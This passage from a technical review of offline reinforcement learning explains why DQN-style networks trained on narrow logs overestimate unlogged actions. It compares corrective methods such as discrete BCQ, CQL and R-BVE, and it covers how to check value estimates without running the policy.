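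Random actions do not explain the difference either. After an early period, the agents that produced the DQN Replay Dataset acted randomly only 1% of the time, while the single-policy log had about 16 times as many random actions. Those actions show what happens after one unusual move, but rarely after several in a row.

Suppose a game has 18 actions and the frozen policy chooses at random on 20% of steps. It then takes any particular action it does not prefer about once in 90 steps. A particular sequence of five such actions should occur about once in 90⁵, or 5.9 billion, steps, and the log has only 10 million. An earlier version of a learning agent might have preferred those actions and taken the whole sequence many times. A training history therefore contains long sequences of alternative actions as well as single departures from the preferred action.

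Ostrovski and colleagues' tests support this explanation. When they froze the replay buffer instead of the policy, the copy had only a million transitions, but these came from several recent versions of the agent. Its scores fell more slowly than those of the copy that received unlimited new data from one policy. In another version, the active agent repeatedly learned for a million steps and then returned to its earlier weights. This also worked better than using one frozen policy, though not clearly better than freezing the buffer.

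Dataset size and random actions also matter. QR-DQN and REM failed with 1% of the DQN Replay Dataset, even though that sample came from every stage of training. In the paired experiments, a larger buffer helped the passive agent, but it mostly delayed the decline. More random actions by the active agent substantially improved the passive agent's score relative to the active agent's. Some of that improvement could come from the active agent's lower score, since the random actions made it play worse. But raising the randomness of a frozen policy also helped the copy keep its initial performance, even though the active agent's skill did not change.

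The randomness has to affect which actions the log records. When the game itself sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, the difference between active and passive agents hardly changed. These repeats make outcomes less predictable, but they don't make the agent choose a wider range of actions.

### How much the algorithm matters

Agarwal and colleagues argue that learning from logged data failed in earlier studies partly because those studies tested weak algorithms. They repeated the experiment in which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained DDPG on another DDPG agent's full replay buffer, and added TD3, a later algorithm that uses the lower of two value estimates in its targets. On three simulated robots, TD3 clearly outperformed both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data. TD3 was published before the original experiment, which did not include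 it.

Results on the single-policy log limit this argument. QR-DQN and REM had done well on the DQN Replay Dataset, but both failed when Fujimoto and colleagues tested them on the single-policy log. Their DQN also used Adam, with a learning rate close to that of Agarwal and colleagues. The algorithm mattered within each set of experiments, since QR-DQN beat DQN in both, but the choice of log made a larger difference.

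In the paired experiments, Adam improved both agents but left the difference between them about the same, which is a reason to doubt that the optimizer specifically solves the problem of logged data. A passive QR-DQN matched the active Double DQN in Space Invaders and beat it in Breakout, but did worse than a passive Double DQN in the other two games, Pong and Seaquest.

The passive agent performed worse when it made several updates for each one by the active agent, so too little training could not have caused its failure. Agarwal and colleagues found that longer training raised the best scores on their much more varied data, but that scores eventually declined. Poor results on a narrow log therefore don't necessarily mean that the network needs more training.

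On small control tasks, the passive agent fell further behind the active one with deeper networks and less far behind with wider ones. On Atari, the passive agent did as well as the active one when it copied all of the active network's layers except the last and trained only the last layer. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how the trained layers generalize from common actions to rare ones. Someone with only a log can't use this fix, because they have no active agent to copy layers from.

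Letting the passive agent act was more effective. In one test, both agents played and kept separate buffers, and the researchers mixed the passive agent's own data into its training batches. Its disadvantage shrank greatly when its own data made up 10% to 20% of each batch, and disappeared at 50%. The passive agent kept acting throughout training, so the test does not show that a short trial at the end would be enough.

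Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data. The decline that Agarwal and colleagues saw after long training fits this view, but their best scores show that a network can learn a great deal before it declines. The two groups' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both, a network trained with DQN's original optimizer usually did worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The optimistic results come from varied logs, better algorithms and being able to stop training at the right time.

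### No direct comparison of the three networks

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared DQN, Double DQN and Dueling DQN on the same log under the same conditions. One could exist in the medical literature, where these networks are common, but the closest recent work makes only part of this comparison.

*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) trains DQN and Double DQN five times each in the same offline setup, but has no dueling network among its baselines. *DeepEN* (2025), a system for planning tube feeding in intensive care, combines the dueling network with the Double DQN target. Its developers argue that this reduces maximization bias but does not deal with actions that are rare in the data, so they also penalize the values of those actions.

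*A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer* compares the two networks under the same settings. The researchers trained them on CartPole and then reused some of their layers for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Reusing the layers made learning worse for Dueling DQN but not for Double DQN, which could mean that the dueling network's layers are more specific to one task. The result reveals little about learning from a log, because the agents continued to act in the environment as they trained.

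There is good evidence that Double DQN's target does not solve the problem by itself, because all the standard active and passive pairs used it. There is no comparable evidence about the dueling network. A useful experiment would train all four combinations of target and architecture on the same two logs, one varied and one from a single policy, with the same optimizer and number of updates. Both logs are needed because a change that helps on one may not help on the other.

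### What to check in a log before training

For plain DQN, the number of transitions in a log matters less than the number of substantially different policies that produced them. A hospital log may contain decisions by hundreds of doctors, but if they all follow the same guideline, it resembles a log from a single policy. A log from a control system that engineers revised several times may be more varied. Comparing actions in similar states across decision-makers or periods should show how much the policies differ.

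**How often each action occurs in similar states.** Totals for the whole log can hide serious gaps. Suppose a log contains 100,000 treatment decisions:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 57,000 | 2,950 | 50 |
| Severe cases | 10,000 | 22,000 | 8,000 |

Treatment C accounts for 8% of all decisions but only 50 of the 60,000 decisions in mild cases. If next states have the same mix of cases, the estimated value of C in a mild case enters the maximum about 1,200 times for every transition that trains it directly. The network will learn about C mostly from severe cases. Such counts have no universal minimum, but they show which estimates depend mainly on generalization.

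A log can contain an action many times without showing what happens when a policy chooses it repeatedly. For example, doctors may often try treatment B for one day and then return to A. Those records help to estimate the effect of one day of B, but a learned policy that gives B every day will soon reach states that the log does not contain. The useful count is therefore the number of complete or nearly complete courses of B, not the number of days doctors gave it.

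**The recorded action may differ from the one that took effect.** In the paired experiments, randomness inside the game did not help the passive agent. Similarly, missed doses make patients' outcomes noisier without showing what would have happened under a different prescription. If the log also records whether the patient took the dose, it may contain more information about alternatives than the prescriptions suggest.

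The average number of times training uses each transition is the number of updates multiplied by the batch size and divided by the number of transitions. Running the original Atari schedule of 12.5 million updates on a log of 100,000 transitions would use each one 4,000 times, the same as in the 1% test, where QR-DQN and REM collapsed. Fewer updates would reduce the repetition but would not add the actions missing from the log.

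If these checks show that the log is narrow, collecting more data from the same policy is unlikely to help much. Data from a different policy would help more, as would a modest amount of safe variation in the decisions, provided the variation sometimes lasts for more than one step. If neither is possible, the results on single-policy logs give little reason to expect plain DQN to improve on the policy that produced the data.

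## Changing the update for logged data

If a log covers a narrow range of behavior and nobody can add to it, the only option left is to change how the network learns from it. The methods in this section keep a DQN-style network with one output per action. Each method limits the influence of estimated values that can't be checked against the log, and has at least one setting that controls how strict that limit is.

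### Restricting the maximum to common actions

Discrete batch-constrained Q-learning (discrete BCQ) ignores actions that the behaviour policy was unlikely to take. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced it in their benchmark of nine Atari games. A second set of output layers, $G(a \mid s)$, learns to predict the logged action in each state, as in ordinary classification. BCQ then admits an action only if its predicted probability, relative to that of the likeliest action, exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

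$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_b G(b \mid s)} > \tau$$

The greedy policy chooses among the admitted actions only, and so does the training target. Otherwise the target is Double DQN's:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*; \theta^-), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'\ \text{admitted}} Q(s', a'; \theta)$$

Suppose the predicted probabilities of three actions are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Dividing each by the largest gives 1, 0.42 and 0.25. At a threshold of 0.3, BCQ excludes the third action, however high its estimated value. A threshold of 0 allows every action, which gives ordinary Q-learning. Raising it to 1 leaves only the most likely action, which gives imitation.

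In the earlier one-state example, BCQ excludes the unlogged action, "leave", so the target for "stay" is 0.99 times the current estimate for "stay". The estimate converges to the correct value of 0, and the policy chooses "stay".

With a threshold of 0.3, BCQ beat all the other methods, including DQN, QR-DQN and REM, in all nine benchmark games. Those three had done poorly on these single-policy logs. But in most games BCQ only matched the DQN that had produced the data, when that DQN played without its added random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to true learning from a batch.

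The threshold probably explains much of that result. About 16% of the actions in these logs were random. In a game with 18 actions, the frozen policy's preferred action would make up about 85% of the choices in a state, and each other action about 0.9%. The ratio of the second figure to the first is roughly 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.3. With an accurate behaviour model, only the preferred action would therefore remain, and the Q-values would matter only where the model did not clearly identify that action.

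A relative threshold can also exclude actions with plenty of data. In the earlier hospital example, the mild cases included 57,000 decisions for treatment A, 2,950 for B and 50 for C. The ratio for B is 0.052, so BCQ with a threshold of 0.3 would never choose B for a mild case, despite the 2,950 recorded outcomes. A hundred times as much data from the same doctors would not change this. A threshold of 0.05 would admit B and still exclude C, whose ratio is 0.0009.

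The behaviour model can also be wrong. If it doesn't distinguish mild cases from severe ones, it may allow C in mild cases because doctors often gave it in severe ones.

### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't need a model of the behaviour policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss. For a logged action $a_{\text{log}}$ with target $y$, the new loss is

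$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{log}})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y - Q(s,a_{\text{log}})\big)^2$$

The first term in the brackets, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when some other action has a higher value than the logged one. The penalty's weight $\alpha$ is the main setting to choose.

To find the effect on each action, let $p(a)$ be that action's share of the sum, $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$. The derivative of the penalty is $\alpha\, p(a)$ for an unlogged action and $\alpha\,(p(a) - 1)$ for the logged one. Suppose the logged action has a value of 0 and the unlogged one 0.1. The share of the unlogged action is

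$$p = \frac{e^{0.1}}{1 + e^{0.1}} = \frac{1.105}{2.105} = 0.525$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes the unlogged value down with a strength of $0.525\alpha$. The logged action has a share of 0.475, so its derivative is $-0.525\alpha$, and the penalty pushes its value up with the same strength. Both pushes weaken as the unlogged value falls relative to the logged one, to only about $0.047\alpha$ once it is 3 lower.

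These pushes always cancel out, so the penalty cannot directly lower all of a state's action values together. In a dueling network, it sends no gradient to the value stream and acts only on the advantages. The overall level of the values falls indirectly, when the targets stop using the inflated values of unlogged actions.

The upward push can also make a logged action's value too high. In the one-state example with a weight of 1, if "leave" were held at −3, "stay" would settle at about 1.3 instead of the correct 0. This error disappears as "leave" falls further. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight, the average estimated value under the learned policy does not exceed the true one, but they do not prove this for each action. Their proofs cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

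For Atari, they added the penalty to QR-DQN and trained it on random samples of the DQN Replay Dataset. They set the penalty's weight to 4 for the 1% sample and to 1 for the 10% sample. Seno and Imai (2021) repeated the 1% experiment in *d3rlpy*, a software library for offline reinforcement learning, with ten runs per game, and added discrete BCQ. The table gives raw game scores on the 1% samples.

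| Game | QR-DQN | REM | CQL | CQL, repeated | BCQ, from the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | −6.9 | 19.3 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Breakout | 7.9 | 11.0 | 61.1 | 89.8 | 40.7 |
| Q*bert | 384 | 343 | 14,012 | 15,792 | 8,059 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 500 | 779 | 821 | 1,005 |
| Asterix | 166 | 387 | 592 | 1,637 | 857 |

CQL beat QR-DQN and REM in all five games, by a factor of 36 in Q*bert. The repeat also found large gains in Pong, Breakout and Q*bert. Discrete BCQ also did far better than QR-DQN there, so much of the benefit seems to come from handling unlogged actions in some way, rather than from CQL's particular method. Every method scored poorly in Seaquest, far below the 6,415 that Double DQN averaged in *Deep Double Q-learning*, where it could act in the game.

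In Asterix, CQL scored nearly three times as high in the replication as in the original, and QR-DQN's score rose by a similar factor, to 551. Seno and Imai report the best policy from each run, whereas Kumar and colleagues report returns after a fixed amount of training, which may explain part of the difference.

CQL's advantage was smaller with ten times as much data:

| Game | QR-DQN, 10% | REM, 10% | CQL, 10% |
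|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.1 | 8.9 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 151 | 87 | 269 |
| Q*bert | 7,091 | 8,624 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 2,985 | 3,937 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 189 | 75 | 156 |

REM did slightly better in Seaquest, and QR-DQN did slightly better in Asterix. On the first 20% of the recorded history, CQL with a penalty weight of 0.5 generally performed similarly to or better than both. This makes sense because a larger and more varied log leaves fewer unlogged actions for the penalty to correct.

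A badly chosen weight can make the estimated values far too low or far too high. In the experiments on simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues let the algorithm adjust the weight to keep the penalty near a chosen limit. With a low limit, the weight sometimes rose into the millions and the values fell to about −1 million. With a high limit and data from human demonstrations, the values sometimes exceeded +1 million. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. A weight of 4 is strong when rewards lie between −1 and 1, but would hardly matter if typical rewards were in the thousands.

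### Keeping unlogged actions out of the target

Another approach is to take the maximum out of training altogether. In behaviour value estimation, the target uses the next action in the log:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{log}};\theta^-)$$

The SARSA-style network that did better than Double DQN on small Atari logs estimates the value of the behaviour policy. In the one-state example, it learns the correct value of 0 for "stay". But "leave" still has its initial value of 0.1, so the greedy policy chooses "leave".

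Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a ranking penalty, which gives regularized behaviour value estimation (R-BVE):

$$w(s)\sum_{a \neq a_{\text{log}}} \max\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{log}}) + \nu,\ 0\big)^2$$

The margin $\nu$ was 0.05 on Atari. If the logged action has a value of 0 and the other has a value of 0.1, the term is 0.15² = 0.0225, and its gradient raises the logged value and lowers the other. Unlike CQL's penalty, the term has no effect once the unlogged value is at least 0.05 below the logged one.

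On its own, this penalty would favor any common action, even a bad one. The factor $w(s)$ reduces that problem by giving more weight to successful episodes. It equals $e^{(G - \bar G)/0.5}$, where $G$ is the logged return from that state and $\bar G$ is the average return. An action followed by a return 1 above average gets a weight of 7.4, and one followed by a return 1 below average gets 0.14.

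Gulcehre and colleagues chose a penalty strength of 0.005 by testing policies on nine Atari games, then used it unchanged on 37 others. On those 37, R-BVE had a higher median score than discrete BCQ, CQL and REM. This is good evidence that the setting transfers between games, at least when rewards are on a similar scale. The comparison may be a little unfair to CQL, which used the fixed weight from its original paper.

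When the parts were tested separately on the nine games, the ranking penalty brought the largest improvement on the full logs, both with and without a maximum in the target. On small logs, removing the maximum mattered more for accuracy, because Q-learning with the ranking penalty still severely overestimated action values. Training directly on observed returns, without bootstrapping, worked poorly.

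R-BVE also did best on four DeepMind Lab tasks with logs from agents in training. With logs from a trained agent, however, simple imitation beat every offline method tested when the log was noise-free, and R-BVE beat imitation only when the log had added random actions.

The main weakness of behaviour value estimation is that its estimate of an action's value depends on what the logged policy did next. Suppose entering a room leads to a choice between an action worth 10 and one worth 0, and the logged policy took the better one a tenth of the time. Without discounting, the estimated value of entering is 1. If the agent can get a reward of 2 by staying outside, the greedy policy will never enter, although it would choose the action worth 10 once inside.

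A single greedy improvement is sometimes enough to reach the best policy. Gulcehre and colleagues prove this for deterministic, finite, undiscounted tasks with only two possible final rewards, provided the logged policy has some chance of success wherever success is possible. In a small grid where one improvement did not reach the best policy, it still raised the value of a random policy from −9.5 to 42.2, compared with 42.4 for the best policy. Both results assume exact values, which a network trained on a narrow log will not have.

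**Implicit Q-learning**, proposed by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, learns a separate state value $V(s)$ that lies between the average and the maximum of the logged actions' values. It uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for the action value. To train $V$, it weights the squared difference between $Q(s,a_{\text{log}})$ and $V(s)$ by $\kappa$ when the action value is higher and by $1-\kappa$ when it is lower. This makes $V(s)$ an expectile of the logged actions' values, which equals their average at $\kappa = 0.5$ and approaches their maximum as $\kappa$ approaches 1.

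In the room example, $V$ settles where the two weighted pulls balance:

$$\kappa \times 0.1 \times (10 - V) = (1-\kappa) \times 0.9 \times V$$

This gives $V = 1$ at $\kappa = 0.5$, about 2.1 at 0.7, and 5 at 0.9. At 0.7, the agent would barely prefer entering to taking the reward of 2, and at 0.9 it would clearly prefer entering. But raising $\kappa$ also gives more influence to logged actions whose values the network overestimates, so the maximization bias gradually returns.

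The standard version trains a separate policy to imitate the logged actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. This step matters when adapting the method to DQN, because an agent that simply took the action with the highest Q-value could still choose an unlogged action whose value was never checked during training.

Seno and Imai tested implicit Q-learning only on continuous robot tasks and left it out of their Atari comparison. CQL scored higher on six of their 12 main logs, and implicit Q-learning scored higher on the other six, including all three that mixed expert and mediocre play.

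### Taking a low estimate from several networks

Caution can also come from training several networks and trusting the lowest estimate. Maxmin Q-learning, by Lan and colleagues, does this for every action before taking the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_i Q_i(s',a')$$

More networks make the estimate lower. Clipped double estimates use the lower value from two networks, and the original BCQ for continuous actions softened this by mixing in the higher one:

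$$\lambda \min(Q_1,Q_2) + (1-\lambda)\max(Q_1,Q_2)$$

If the two estimates are 4 and 6, the minimum is 4, and a $\lambda$ of 0.75 gives 4.5. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the average of the two estimates and subtract a multiple of half the difference between them. They set the multiple to 1 throughout, which again gives the minimum, 5 − 1 = 4. They use this lower estimate to choose the actions that enter the targets.

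These methods rely on networks giving different value estimates for actions with little data. But Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's results with groups of networks suggested that similar estimates are weak evidence that a value is right. Networks trained on the same log can all learn from the same unrepresentative cases or lucky outcomes, whatever their starting weights.

Kumar and colleagues measured the error in such estimates on three logs from the simulated robot Hopper. The table gives the estimated value of the learned policy minus its actual return.

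| Log | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 4 | Lowest of 10 | Lowest of 20 | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre and expert play | 3.7 million | 2.9 million | 320,000 | 24,000 | −43 |
| Mixed policies | 15 million | 60,000 | 8,900 | 2,500 | −11 |
| Mediocre play | 26 trillion | 440 million | 1.1 trillion | 885,000 | −7 |

Using twenty networks greatly reduced the errors, but the estimates were still useless. On the third log, ten networks did worse than four. These results are for continuous actions, and a DQN with a few actions may behave better. They still show that taking a minimum does not guarantee a low estimate. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* notes that methods relying only on such ensembles can need up to 500 networks.

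### The cost of caution

A log often contains a good action that the behaviour policy seldom took, and a cautious method may reject it along with the bad ones. For example, suppose a state has two actions that each end the episode, and the log is large enough to determine both their values exactly. The common action makes up 95% of the log and is worth 1, while the rare one makes up 5% and is worth 2.

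BCQ with a threshold of 0.3 ignores the rare action, because its relative frequency is 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. For CQL in a table, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{f(a)} - 1\right)$$

where $f(a)$ is how often the log contains the action in that state and $p(a)$ is again its share of the exponentials. When an action is rare, $f(a)$ is small and the deduction is large.

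| Method | Value of common action (correct: 1) | Value of rare action (correct: 2) | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 1.00 | 2.00, but not admitted | common |
| CQL, weight 1 | 1.13 | −0.44 | common |
| CQL, weight 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.08 | rare |
| R-BVE, Atari settings | 1.00 | 1.92 | rare |

CQL chooses the better action only if the weight on its penalty is below about 0.106. R-BVE does well here because its penalty is weak and gives more weight to successful episodes. It would do worse in the room example, where the good action comes later.

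The same caution is useful if the rare action's high value is due to chance. An action taken in 5% of decisions appears once in a log of 20 decisions and a million times in a log of 20 million. BCQ's threshold and CQL with a fixed weight treat these two logs alike, although only the smaller one gives much reason to doubt the action's value.

Kumar and colleagues show that the weight CQL needs for its guarantee falls as the log grows. They also describe a tabular version that divides the penalty by the number of times the log contains the action. A neural network has no such count for states that are similar but not identical, so using this version with DQN would require estimating the count.

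Too much caution can affect the estimated values of states as well as the choice of action. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that CQL's average value estimates on simulated robots were well below the highest returns in the logs. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an average state may be worth less than the best recorded episode. But low estimates could still lead a policy to avoid states with better rewards.

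### Recent attempts to be less cautious

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid inflated values without lowering everything outside the log.

Liu and colleagues train a model to predict the reward and next state for an unlogged action, then compute a target from the prediction. They cap this imagined value at the highest value among the logged actions in the same state, and add a small constant $\delta$:

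$$y_{\text{unlogged}} = \min\left(\text{imagined value},\ \text{best logged value}\right) + \delta$$

If the best logged action has a value of 5, an imagined value of 3.2 stays at 3.2, and one of 8.9 is lowered to 5. With a short list of actions and $\delta$ at zero or below, the cap prevents any unlogged action from having a higher value than the best logged one, so the maximum is the same as if the agent had considered only logged actions. The imagined values therefore seem more useful for continuous control, where they can guide a separate policy network, than for DQN.

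Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, move the target part of the way towards the network's current estimate for the policy's own action, $\pi(s)$. They also subtract a penalty for the distance between that action and the logged one:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y - \upsilon\gamma\big(y - Q(s,\pi(s))\big) - \gamma\,\omega\,(\pi(s) - a_{\text{log}})^2$$

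With an ordinary target of 10, a current estimate of 6, $\upsilon = 0.5$ and a discount of 0.99, the second term lowers the target to 8.02, which slows sudden growth in the estimate. But if the estimate and the target have both risen to 10, the term is zero, however wrong they are. The update then relies on the last term to limit overestimation. This term requires actions to be numbers with meaningful distances between them, which is true of motor forces but not of joystick buttons.

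*Penalizing Infeasible Actions* also relies on actions being continuous. It trains the network to give the lowest possible value to actions far outside the robot's physical range, so that value estimates tend to decrease outside the range of the data. A DQN has no infeasible actions to penalize, because each output stands for an action the agent can take. The method also scales the rewards and normalizes the activity in each layer. A DQN could adopt both changes, but the experiments don't test this.

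*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines a conservative penalty with targets that follow the logged trajectory for several steps. These targets keep the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy, so the penalty doesn't have to be as severe. Kim and Oh report large improvements over single-step methods and prove that the learned policy can match or exceed the behaviour policy. Multi-step targets would be easy to add to a DQN.

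These four methods and Zhang and colleagues' method were all tested on D4RL's continuous control tasks, and none of their main results comes from a network that chooses from a discrete list of actions. The older Atari experiments are therefore more relevant to training a DQN, even though the newer methods score better on robot tasks.

### Choosing a method for a log

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same discrete-action logs, so the table combines evidence from different tests with the worked examples above. The right threshold or weight also depends on the log, and someone who cannot run the policy has to choose that setting without seeing how the policy scores.

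| Type of log | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One skilled policy with almost no variation | Imitation | Cannot do much better than the logged policy |
| One policy with some random actions | Discrete BCQ with a threshold near 0.3 | May only recover the same policy without its random actions |
| Small log from many different policies | CQL with a fairly high weight, allowing for the reward scale | Rejects good actions that are rare in the log |
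| Large log from many different policies | R-BVE, or CQL with a low weight | May do little better than QR-DQN, which is worth training for comparison |
| Good actions that are rare but have many records | R-BVE, or discrete BCQ with a lower threshold | Admits some actions with too little data |
| Good actions that poor ones usually follow | Discrete BCQ with a low threshold, or implicit Q-learning with a high expectile | Maximization bias returns, and implicit Q-learning has less evidence behind it for discrete actions |

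## Checking a value estimate without running the policy

Neither the training loss nor the network's own estimate of the policy's value shows that a policy learned from a log is good.

The loss can be low while the values are wrong, because it compares each output with a target computed partly from the network's own estimates. In the one-state example, the loss fell to zero while the value of "stay" was 9.9 too high. The loss can also be low because the network has learned very little. If the only reward comes at the end of a 13-step episode, a network that outputs 0 for everything has no error on 12 of the 13 transitions.

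A high predicted value is weak evidence that a policy is good, because the greedy policy tends to pick actions whose values the network overestimates. If two networks learn from the same log, the one that predicts the higher value may have larger errors rather than a better policy.

### Comparing predictions with the log

The first check uses episodes kept out of training. For each recorded step, it compares the network's value for the logged action with the discounted return that followed, calculated using rewards defined as in training. Single returns are noisy, so the comparison should use averages, for example over all steps with predicted values between 4 and 6.

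The averages can differ even if the network is right. The returns depend on the behaviour policy's later choices, whereas the network estimates the return if the greedy policy made those choices. In the earlier room example, the average return after entering is 1, but the correct Q-value is 10.

When the estimates are above the logged returns, the greedy policy may be better than the one that produced the log, or the estimates may be too high. At the last decision of an episode there are no later choices, so the average estimate should match the average return there. Estimates below the returns are a clearer sign of a problem, because either they are too low or the greedy policy is worse than the logged one.

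Training a second network with the next logged action in its target, as SARSA does, helps to check the Q-network. The second network estimates the behaviour policy's value, so its predictions should match the logged returns. If they don't, the recorded state or the network is probably inadequate, and the Q-network may well have the same fault. If they do, the difference between the two networks' estimates is the improvement that the Q-network predicts over the behaviour policy, but the logged returns don't confirm that improvement.

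The second check, also used in online training, is to look for values above the largest possible return. Here it should cover every action, not only the logged ones. Suppose the only rewards are +15 if a patient survives and −15 if the patient dies. Any value above 15 is impossible, and an average of 15 would mean that nobody dies. Some developers clip the targets to the possible range. This stops the values from growing indefinitely but makes the check much less useful, so they should also count how many values lie at or near the limit.

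The third check is how often the log contains the greedy action in similar states. A classifier that predicts the logged action, like the one in BCQ, estimates the probability of that action in each state. As with the earlier treatment counts, an average over the whole log can hide gaps, so the sickest patients need a separate average.

The fourth check is to retrain from several random seeds and compare the chosen actions. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, did something similar with records of patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They used a randomly initialized algorithm to sort the patients' measurements into 100 clusters, then learned a treatment policy from the clusters. Four reruns chose the same treatment as the first run only 26% of the time. Agreement fell to 14%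 with 200 clusters. With 25 possible treatments, policies that chose evenly at random would agree 4% of the time.

Those reruns changed how the patient's state was described, but not a network's starting weights. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) examined a dueling network with the Double DQN target on sepsis records and found that the random seed, time step, input features and reward could each change the learned policy considerably.

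When networks trained with different random seeds choose different actions, the disagreement is harmless if those actions are about equally good. Otherwise, any estimate of a policy's benefit applies to only one of several policies that the same procedure could have produced. Agreement is only weak evidence that the chosen action is good, because networks trained on the same log can make the same errors.

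### Importance sampling

These checks can expose a bad estimate, but they don't say how well the learned policy would do. Estimating that from data gathered under another policy is called off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling, the basis of many such methods, uses the returns in the log and gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $b$ the behaviour policy, the weight of an episode is

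$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimate is the average of $w$ times the return. It is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take.

A greedy policy gives every action except one a probability of 0, so an episode has zero weight unless the behaviour policy took the greedy action at every step. The table shows how rare these complete matches become if the behaviour policy takes the greedy action with the same probability at each step.

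| Probability of the greedy action | Complete match over 5 steps | Complete match over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 0.8 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 87 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 1.3 | 1 in 2.8 |

If each logged action has a 0.8 probability of matching the action the evaluated policy would choose, a log of 10,000 episodes with 20 steps each would have about 115 episodes that match at every step, and almost certainly none if the probability were 0.25.

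The few matches also get very large weights. Suppose each episode has two steps, and the behaviour policy takes the greedy action half the time. A match has a probability of 1/4 and a weight of 4, so a log of eight episodes has two matches on average. If it has three, each with the maximum return of 1, the estimate is 3 × 4 / 8 = 1.5, which is above the maximum possible return. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which gives 12/12 = 1. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but adds some bias, and the estimate still relies on only three episodes.

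A low effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a useful warning sign. Six episodes with weights of 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 225/105, so they carry about as much information as 2.1 equally weighted episodes.

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward using only the choices made up to that point. This helps if rewards arrive throughout the episode, but not if the only reward comes at the end.

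In many logs, the behaviour policy's probabilities are also unknown and have to be estimated. If a model estimates a true probability of 0.8 as 0.75 at every step, the weight of a 20-step match is (0.8/0.75)²⁰ ≈ 3.6 times its correct value.

Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give some probability to more than one action, which gives more episodes a weight above zero. The estimate applies to that mixed policy, so anyone who relies on it should deploy the mixed policy rather than the greedy one.

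### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the need for complete matches. It freezes the learned policy $\pi$ and trains a new network on the log with the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s'); \theta^-\big)$$

This method trains a new network with DQN's target, but replaces the maximum over next actions with the value of the action the frozen policy would take. The policy's estimated value is the new network's average $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the first states of the episodes. The earlier test for separating maximization bias from instability uses the same procedure.

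The procedure removes most of the maximization bias if the log contains the policy's actions often enough. It does not solve the problem of actions missing from the log.

In the one-state example, the learned policy takes "leave", an action that never appears in the log. If the new network shares nothing between actions, fitted Q evaluation estimates the policy's value as whatever value the network initially gave "leave", such as −0.1 or +0.1. The true value is −1, and further training on the log would not bring the estimate any closer.

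Doubly robust evaluation combines the two approaches. It starts from a model's estimates, $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$, and corrects them with the logged rewards:

$$V_{DR}(s_t) = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[\,r_t + \gamma V_{DR}(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the logged action. For a greedy policy, it is zero whenever the logged action differs from the greedy one, and the estimate for that state is then $\hat V(s_t)$. If the behaviour policy takes the greedy action a quarter of the time, three quarters of the episodes contribute only the model's estimate for their first state. The method is right on average if the probabilities are correct, but this depends on rare matches with very large weights, which a log of ordinary size may not contain.

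### Choosing when to stop training

Networks trained offline can get worse with further training, so someone has to choose when to stop, as well as the learning rate, the penalty weight and other settings. In the 2020 Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues chose when to stop by testing the networks in the games. A user with only a log cannot do this and will probably get worse results from the same algorithm. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a 2025 study of hospital records, notes that offline reinforcement learning still has no standard way to choose settings and that policies often do well in development but fail in use.

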